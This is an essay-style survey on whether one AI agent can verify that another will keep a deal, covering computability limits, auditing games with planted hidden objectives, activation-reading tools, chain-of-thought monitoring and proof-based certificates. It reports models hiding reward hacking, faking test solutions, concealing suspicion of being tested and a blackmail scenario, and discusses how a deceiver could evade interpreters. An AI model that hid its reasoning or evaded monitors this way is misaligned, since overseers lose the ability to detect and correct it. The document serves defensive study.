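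The claim that no mind can understand itself doesn't follow from the theorem without a further assumption, which Charlesworth calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. According to this thesis, to understand something fully, you must be able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth doesn't argue for or against the thesis, and he accepts that the theorem by itself limits only an agent's ability to prove things about itself. The theorem also doesn't rule out two different agents understanding each other, because each could do better than the other on a different program. A's task is also much smaller than the one in the theorem, since A doesn't need to prove how B would answer every halting question to find out whether B means to keep a deal.

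Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, draws stronger conclusions. He cites Charlesworth's theorem and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But an agent might well be able to explain why it kept a deal even if it couldn't prove everything about its answers to halting questions. Yampolskiy also claims that a complex AI's decisions would be unexplainable even to another AI, because an explanation is either simplified, and therefore inaccurate, or just a copy of the model. This repeats the argument about the length of faithful explanations, and the reply is again that A wants one fact about B, not a complete account. He adds that a mind can never fully understand another mind that has many more possible states. If that is right, it favors using a more powerful interpreter, since A could have more states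 than B.

### Supervising the supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita argues that getting a second AGI to check an AGI that humans can't check only moves the problem. He starts with AIs that rewrite themselves, which he represents with a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

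If each AGI in a tower supervises the one below and also rewrites itself in this way, the same theorem applies to every supervisor, so no algorithm can guarantee that they will all keep supervising correctly. Adding another level doesn't help, because nobody checks the supervisor at the top. Gumbau Mezquita presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants AIs to oversee AIs. A supervisor weaker than its subject will miss something, and one strong enough to miss nothing is as hard to verify as the subject.

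Both sides of the dilemma rest on assumptions that need not hold for A and B. The proof that a weak supervisor can miss things concerns supervisors that see only the subject's outputs on a limited set of inputs, but A can read B's code. The proof about strong supervisors assumes that they keep rewriting themselves. A may need to be able to run any program B could run, but it doesn't need to change itself while it is checking B. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certification can last if a system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that a single fixed, finite system can in principle be checked. A and B could therefore agree not to modify themselves until the deal is over. This would be a real sacrifice for an agent that expects to improve quickly, but it may be worth making for a deal that lasts a week.

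The question of who checks the supervisor remains, but it matters most to outsiders who have to rely on A's verdict, since A has to trust its own reasoning whatever it does.

### Agents that predict each other consistently

Fallenstein and colleagues have shown that equally powerful agents can model each other without contradiction under certain idealised conditions. They replace the halting oracle with a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

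This freedom to answer at random prevents the contradiction. Consider a contrary program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can consistently answer all such questions about programs that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1.

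They also prove that agents that use the oracle to choose their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. Each knows the other's odds perfectly but still can't guess the other's choice better than chance.

In the deal between A and B, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to cheat. Two agents of this kind would read each other flawlessly, and each would learn that the other was going to cheat. Predicting each other is therefore not enough for cooperation, because B's choice also has to depend on what it learns about A.

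Reflective oracles are highly idealised, since no algorithm can implement one and all the agents must consult the same one. If a game has several equilibria, each equilibrium has an oracle that leads to it, so agents that share an oracle have in effect already agreed on which equilibrium to play. If A and B each had its own oracle, A might prepare for one equilibrium while B prepared for another.

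Later work uses reflective oracles to study agents that learn about each other from experience. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other agents will actually do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that agents with such beliefs learn to predict each other in repeated games. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. If the set lacks those responses, an agent that responds optimally may do something the others consider impossible.

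*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such a set, which contains every strategy that a computer can carry out. When the agents know which game they are repeating, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. They also do so when they don't know the game, if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones picked more often, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

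These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of estimates that get closer and closer to the right answer. But the program can't determine how close its current estimate is. A might therefore have an excellent estimate of what B will do without knowing whether it is good enough to justify signing the deal. The agents are also certain to predict each other well only in the long run. B may need only one chance to cheat, and could take it while A is still learning. So these results show that mutual prediction isn't contradictory in principle, but they don't provide a method A could use before a deadline.

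### Better ideas instead of faster hardware

Greater intelligence might help where more computing power doesn't. In the shipment program, for instance, a faster computer could check sizes forever without finishing, but a little algebra settled them all.

Charlesworth's more impressive example is a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that this program never halts. Faster hardware would only have let them search further. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, worked by translating the problem into a very different area of mathematics. An interpreter much better than people at finding such translations might prove things about B that now look impossible to prove.

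Ordinary software also tends to be easier to analyse than the worst case. Charlesworth mentions a tool, built by a team coordinated by Microsoft Research, that proves some real operating-system programs halt. Programmers usually have a reason to expect their loops to finish, and the tool only has to find it. If trained networks also work for reasons that a clever enough reader could find, a superintelligent A might describe B in terms of goals, plans and beliefs, much as a programmer describes software in terms of functions instead of individual instructions. It might also define cheating exactly, which nobody has managed to do.

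Greater intelligence also has limits. A cannot recover a string of random bits if the function that scrambled it is secure, because there is no pattern to find. And if B is as intelligent as A, it can use its intelligence to make itself harder to read. Greater intelligence is therefore most likely to help A interpret an agent that came out of ordinary training and has never tried to hide anything, or one that wants A to understand it.

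## How well are models read today, and do stronger interpreters read better?

Researchers can train a secret into a model and test whether someone who doesn't know it can find it. They can also test tools that translate a model's activations into words. Today's interpreters find some secrets and miss many others. There is very little evidence on whether a more capable interpreter would find more, and researchers can't yet observe one superintelligence reading another.

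### Looking for a planted secret

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model (the program that scores a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, in which some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

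A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version in which an AI investigates. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again by one of two methods. This produced 56 models to investigate (14 × 2 × 2).

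The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each subject, used whatever extra tool it had, and handed in ten guesses. Another model then judged whether any of the ten was right. With 16 attempts for each subject and tool, the results included these:

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
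| A helper model that writes many passages for the subject to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the subject to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the subject's answers | 51.6% |
| A change to the subject's activations that pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools just run the subject on a wider range of inputs. Tools that look inside the subject helped a little with the easiest group, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With subjects whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The push towards honesty did harm because subjects began to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

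Running the subject worked better than reading it here, but that may be due more to the secrets than to the methods. A subject that flatters everyone reveals this in ordinary conversation, but one that cheats only in a rare situation would not, and more conversation would be unlikely to help.

AuditBench doesn't compare weak investigators with strong ones, because Haiku 4.5 did all the investigating. It does suggest that a better investigator would find more, since Haiku often overlooked evidence it already had. One subject faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the answers the tests expected. Haiku had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few recurring patterns, called features, for people or models to name. The tool found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but Haiku kept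 asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

The subjects in these tests may also have been unusually easy to read. A short period of extra training changes only a small part of a network, so a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops over all of training. The investigator also knew that every subject had a secret. It always submitted ten guesses and never had to decide whether a subject was hiding anything, so the tests don't measure how often it would accuse an honest agent.

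### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in English. Their method uses two modified copies of the subject:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation from the subject, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it.
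2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

The success score is 1 − E/E₀, where E is the average squared error of the reconstructions and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The method's main advantage is that people can train such a pair without knowing what any activation means.

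The score doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The descriptions still contain false claims at a substantial rate, which doesn't fall as training continues. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, a description may name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Claims are more often right when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur from one word to the next.

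The best support for the method comes from checks that don't use the reconstruction score. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

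They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

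An auditing exercise gives a better idea of what this could do for A. The subject was a model trained to do whatever it believed its reward model would score highly. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the subject's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions but no training data, and in less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools instead.

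That is a real improvement, but an interpreter that misses a motive more than five times in six is too unreliable to trust. The result also depended on reading the right layer, which the researchers knew from earlier work. Descriptions of a later layer often named particular biases but didn't mention reward models. Auditors that could search the early training documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately. A might therefore learn more from a record of B's training than from B's weights, if B can supply a genuine record.

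Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made readers for three Claude models, and the one for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, did best on four of five tests. This isn't good evidence that stronger interpreters read better, because the readers had different amounts of training and each was a copy of the model it read, so the model being read changed along with the reader. More computing power would certainly help with the amount of text a reader has to generate. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens.

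A may not want to rely on a modified copy of B to learn what B is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the copy may report honestly even when the original would lie, because training rewards it for capturing the activation fully. A could also use a different model as the reader. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a design in which one language model explains features found in another, with an adapter to convert between the two models' internal formats. A might not need to build a new reader each time B changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a reader built for one model works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of it.

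Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for soup" whenever B planned to cheat, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into the activation, the score would be excellent but A would learn nothing about the plan from the description.

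There is some evidence for this worry. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good, and much simpler tools classified the same activations more accurately. The paper also compares an ordinary reader with one that started its training on implausible descriptions. A model acting as judge rated 7.6% of the ordinary reader's claims plausible, but only 0.7% of the other reader's. A reader's claims evidently depend a good deal on how its training began.

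### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which can't invent an explanation because it is a fixed calculation. It uses a thousand texts to estimate how much a small change in an activation would, on average, raise or lower the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later on. If h is an activation, J is the table of its average effects on the model's last layer (mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian), and W is the table that converts the last layer into a score for each word, then the lens ranks words by W × J × h, apart from a rescaling step.

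The lens can reveal calculations that never appear in the output. When asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", however, "nine" appeared among the lens's top words at one depth in the network, and "seven" appeared deeper in.

To check that these words affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. After the model silently chose soccer as its sport, they swapped the lens's pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model then named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. They also split the model's full activation pattern for each of many concepts into a part made from a few lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6% or 7% of the pattern's variation. But swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most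 likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

This could make A's task easier. When the researchers suppress the part of a model's activations that the lens reads, the model still speaks fluently but has trouble with more complex reasoning. If B has to think a plan through before it can cheat, A may need to search only a small part of B's activations. Optimists about circuit discovery have been unable to name a helpful structure of this kind. In a model that its trainers had made prone to writing malicious code, the lens picked up the words "secretly" and "trick".

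But models also act on information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 read a story set in the past and continued it correctly in the past tense, although "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear when the model had to say when the story took place. A search for "cheat" could therefore miss a B that cheats by habit.

The lens also works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. The lens involves no intelligence, so a stronger interpreter could improve on these results only by making better use of its word lists or by inventing a better lens.

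### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

An agent can't prove everything about itself, but it may still know useful things that an outsider has to work out. If so, A might learn more by asking B, or a copy of B, than by studying B's weights.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict facts about its own answers, such as whether it would prefer a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from a record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, even when the second was generally more capable, as when GPT-4o predicted Llama 3 70B. The advantage held only for simple tasks. The second model also saw only behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would predict itself better than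 an interpreter that can see its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5's self-reports by planting concepts in its activations. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought there and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning, and this worked for most of the concepts they tried. If they instead planted nothing and made the model begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". That report was false, but it wasn't random, because the lens had already picked up "elephant" while the model was reading the question.

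B's self-knowledge is useful to A only if B reports it honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes auditing models without access to their activations by training them to report their hidden objectives. It builds on earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. But the models tested in AuditBench could confess to their behaviours, and after some training they mostly stopped confessing while the behaviours continued. B would have the same reason to keep quiet, and no reason to volunteer for honesty training unless the deal depended on it.

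### When several readings fit

Suppose B keeps a deal if the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain or if it has promised to. One group of neurons compares the penalty with the gain, another checks for a promise, and either is enough to make B keep the deal. In every situation A has tested, the penalty exceeded the gain and B had promised. A circuit containing only the first group then matches B's answers perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only the second. But A would predict from the first circuit that B will cheat when the penalties lapse, and from the second that it won't.

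Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several explanations routinely fit the same network, at least when the network is very small. They trained networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit didn't help, because several algorithms could fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it.

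If A has thought of both readings, it can settle the question about penalties by running B in a situation where the penalties no longer apply. A more intelligent interpreter is more likely to think of both readings and to find a test that distinguishes them.

A more powerful interpretive method can also mislead. To show that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. They then replace the activations that supposedly hold the result of one step with those from a different input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use only simple maps, but the test doesn't require this. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be as complicated as you like, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm can be matched to any network. They even got perfect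 scores on this test with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task being studied, which was to work out who receives the drink in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

A powerful enough interpreter can work out an answer itself and wrongly attribute it to the model it is reading. For example, a spellchecker that reads the description of a chess position records the letters in its activations. In a sense the activations contain the position, but the spellchecker can't play chess. An interpreter with a strong chess engine inside it could decode the position, calculate the best move and report that it had found this move in the activations. A weaker interpreter would correctly find no move there.

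So a more flexible interpreter may find more without knowing more about the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about this in their own method, because a verbalizer is a complete language model that could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A superintelligent A might be especially prone to this error. It could work out from a few hints about B's situation what a cheat in B's position would be thinking, and then wrongly attribute those thoughts to an honest B.

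This matters less if A only wants to predict what B will do. The chess move is useless as an account of the spellchecker, but if the subject were a strong player, it would be a good prediction even if the interpreter had calculated it. If A wants to know what B intends, it needs controls. It could try the same interpreter on a network with random weights, where it should find no plans. It could restrict itself to simple maps, though it might then miss anything B stores in a complicated way. Or it could change the supposed plan and see whether B's behaviour changes to match.

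Even when changing a model's activations has the expected effect, there is some doubt about what those activations represent. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, and altered the activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a stored copy of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards even numbers, would respond to the change in the same way. In the deal, A would face a similar doubt about whether it had found B's plan to cheat or just B's record that cheating would benefit it.

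### Written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they call a model monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing. The chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and a model may not be able to solve a hard problem without writing down the intermediate steps. But the text isn't guaranteed to include everything that influenced the answer.

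In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Similarly, in the odd-number experiment, Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward that was affecting its choice.

Newer models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. For instance, a model penalised during training for what it writes may learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text.

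Comparing a model's text with its activations gives some idea of how much the text leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, as B might in one of A's simulations. They described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On 7 of those 10, it never expressed suspicion in words. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and those cases were conversations about designing tests.

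Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers therefore checked that their measure fell, or at least didn't rise, when they made the tests more realistic, and that it moved as expected when they altered the model's internal sense of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that anything inside the model that responds to artificial-looking questions would pass these checks, whether or not it amounts to a suspicion.

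On one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the written text revealed suspicion more often than the activations did. Sampling 50 points from thousands mostly missed the relevant passage. So A should read both, since neither will catch everything.

### How dependable could these tests become?

In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was optimistic because researchers had quickly progressed from identifying single neurons to finding over 30 million features in one model, and then to tracing circuits that connect features. But he said even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts,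 in which case 30 million would be at most about 3%. He also feared that AI would advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up.

Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. He doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to become highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a major breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Current tools always leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so an interpreter may find evidence of deception, but if it finds none, it can't easily rule deception out. Nanda still wants researchers to combine interpretability with other methods, because each may make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 20% of cheats, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of cheats get past both.

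Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than they look, because a scan that found 95% of serious problems would be a success by Amodei's standard and a failure by Nanda's. Later evidence fits Nanda's view better. In May 2026, Anthropic's own auditors found a planted motive at most 15% of the time when they had no training data. But that test covered one new tool and one subject, and it can't settle what will be possible in ten years.

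One proposed answer to Nanda's objection is to understand nearly all of a model and run only the understood part, which would remove anything hidden in the rest. Nanda doubts this would be enough. The understood part might be a very long list of rules of thumb, each reasonable, that could still combine in ways nobody foresaw. He also thinks a superintelligence might be able to hide something harmful in a system that people believed they understood.

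Nanda's forecast covers only research by humans, and this limit bears directly on A and B. He says he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of human-level AIs did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, which he thinks could well happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. For instance, they might inspect every feature in a network one by one, which would be too much work for any human team.

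## Can a cooperating agent prove what it will do?

The hardness results so far all concern a subject that gives no help, and help can make a hard problem much easier. For example, a 600-digit product of two large primes is very hard to factor, but if someone supplies the primes, checking them takes one multiplication. An honest B that wants the deal has good reason to help, because it gets 2 if A trusts it and 0 if A doesn't.

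B can help by supplying a certificate, a proof or other evidence that is easier to check than to find. This leaves the harder work to B, which can design itself with the proof in mind and rewrite any part that it can't prove safe. Certificates don't contradict Rice's theorem or make NP-hard problems easy. If B offers no certificate, or a faulty one, A refuses the deal, just as it does when its interpreter returns "don't know".

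### Code that comes with a proof

An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine, sometimes has to run code from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way to do this safely, which they called proof-carrying code:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, an exact statement of what outside code may do.
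2. The code's author writes the program, along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the program's instructions what the proof has to establish, and checks that it does.
4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a piece of data. A program may read its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The proof has to show that the program never changes the data when the tag is zero. If someone later alters the program in a way that makes it unsafe, the old proof no longer fits. The kernel therefore doesn't need to know or trust whoever wrote the program.

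Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out certain messages from network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the kernel had to do it only once. The filters then ran faster than filters made safe in other ways. These filters contained no loops. For a program with loops, the programmer also has to supply a fact about each loop that stays true every time it repeats.

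Finding the proofs is harder than checking them. Necula and Lee's software found them automatically for the filters, but no software can do this for every program. An author who can't prove that an instruction is always safe can add a test before it that stops the program if the instruction would be unsafe. The proof is then easier to find, but the program runs more slowly.

The same trick could help B if its network is honest for reasons nobody can turn into a proof. B could put a short program between the network and the outside world that changes any output of "cheat" to "keep". The proof that the combined system never outputs "cheat" is a couple of lines long and doesn't depend on the network's weights. But the program has to recognise cheating, which is easy only if B announces it in a single word. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises an innocent-looking action that will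 ruin A a year later. A proof establishes only what the policy states, so A and B need an exact definition of cheating before B can prove anything about it.

### Questions that a cheat can't answer

A written proof is one kind of certificate. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks randomly chosen questions of a more powerful prover. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate this with a woman who claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. A sceptic pours the two drinks into unmarked cups while her back is turned, and she says which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, he can believe her, even if he can't taste any difference himself.

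Their main example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no relabelling turns one into the other. If two graphs are isomorphic, the relabelling itself is a certificate. If they aren't, nobody knows a kind of written certificate that is always short. B can still convince A that graphs G₁ and G₂ aren't isomorphic:

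1. A secretly picks G₁ or G₂ at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, and sends B the result.
2. B states which of the two graphs it came from.
3. A checks whether B is right, and they repeat the process with a new random choice.

A only has to shuffle labels and compare answers. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful B can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so B can only guess. However powerful B is, its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

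The protocol depends on randomness. If B could predict A's questions, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the result would be an ordinary written proof. The graph protocol also requires A to keep secret which graph it picked, which it can't do in the negotiation because B can watch its computation. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any protocol with secret random choices can be replaced by one with at most two extra messages in which the verifier reveals every random choice as it makes it. In the replacement for the graph protocol, B proves that a certain set of relabelled graphs is twice as large as it would be if G₁ and G₂ were isomorphic. B still mustn't be able to predict A's choices before A makes them, so A needs a source of randomness outside its own code, such as electrical noise.

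### A weak checker and a strong prover

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. If the answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier at least two-thirds of the time, and if it is no, every prover fails at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the protocol can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE, so every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has such a proof, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time. These problems include checking whether a network ever cheats on inputs of limited length, and checking a finite system against the demanding specifications that Gumbau Mezquita used to argue that verification is intractable.

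The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. Write "not x" as 1 − x, "x and y" as x × y, and "x or y" as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The network built earlier from a logic formula cheats when this is true:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

The arithmetic version equals 1 when B cheats and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all eight situations is therefore the number of situations in which B cheats, which is two.

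Suppose B falsely claims that the total is zero. A asks B for the sum over b and c only, with a left as an unknown. The true answer is 1 + a − a², which equals 1 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1. B has to send something else, because the values at 0 and 1 must add up to its claimed total of zero. But two different expressions of this kind agree for very few values of a. A picks a random value for a, usually far larger than 1, and asks B to justify what its expression gives there. B is now almost certainly defending another false claim, with one fewer unknown. After A has done the same for b and c, it can calculate the correct value itself and catch the lie. (They do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, to keep the numbers manageable.)

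For a network built from 300 facts and 1,200 brackets of up to three facts each, a lying B succeeds less than once in 10⁸⁴ attempts. A does about a million multiplications of large numbers, whereas checking every situation would take 2³⁰⁰ runs.

This is as good as A could hope for, but B may be unable to do its part even if it is honest. For its first answer, B has to add up 2²⁹⁹ situations for each value of the remaining fact, which no physical computer can do. Arora and Barak point out that in many known interactive proofs the prover has to solve a harder problem than the one its claim is about, and that nobody knows whether weaker provers would be enough. So although IP = PSPACE shows that A can be weak, B may need more computing power than is physically possible, and a superintelligent B that never cheats could still be unable to prove its honesty this way.

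Researchers have therefore designed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the prover. These proofs work well for claims about a single computation, such as "this program outputs 'keep' on this input". To prove that it keeps the deal in every situation, B needs an argument that covers all situations at once, like the algebra used for the shipment program.

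A can also give up on the general claim and check each answer as it arrives. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed this in the 1980s because no algorithm can verify every program. Their checkers test whether a program is right about the input at hand, sometimes by running it on other inputs too. For example, if a program outputs that two graphs aren't isomorphic, the checker can test it with shuffled copies, just as A tested B. This would work well for a deal made of many small steps, because A could stop at the first bad one, but it is less useful if that first bad step is enough to ruin A.

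### When the claim depends on someone's judgement

If nobody can define cheating exactly, A might rely on its own judgement of particular actions. Complexity theorists represent such a judge as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. The proof that IP = PSPACE then fails, because it works by turning a formula into arithmetic, and an oracle provides only answers.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why no interactive proof can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose B claims that A would approve of an even number of B's 10,000 planned actions. Changing A's verdict on any one action would change whether the claim is true, so A can't check the claim without judging them all.

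Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Roughly, B commits itself to a full list of questions and answers, proves that the result follows from the list, and lets A check a few entries at random. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, A has to judge on the order of 100 questions, however long the list is. This version is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. For oracles with a simple algebraic structure, they also have a protocol in which the verifier asks the oracle a single question.

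Robustness is a reasonable requirement for something like a legal contract, where human judges make mistakes anyway. But the claim "none of these 10,000 actions is a betrayal" isn't robust, because one betrayal makes it false. If A checked actions at random, it would probably miss the betrayal, which may be the only action that matters.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and then prove the answer to a fixed checking program. For 15 and 21 the answer is 3, and the proof is the pair of numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 15 − 2 × 21 = 3. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 must therefore divide 3, so no number larger than 3 can divide both. The checker confirms the equation and confirms that 3 divides both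 numbers, so it accepts no wrong answer, whatever model supplies it.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers it also proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then rewards when the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and some of the steps for finding them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

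Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Soundness was perfect because a person had written the checker and shown that it was correct. Completeness was lower, since the model in the second row answered nearly every question correctly but couldn't prove about two-fifths of those answers. An A that insisted on proof would reject it in those cases. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. Somebody has to invent a proof system before a model can learn it, and nobody has one for proving that an agent means to keep a deal.

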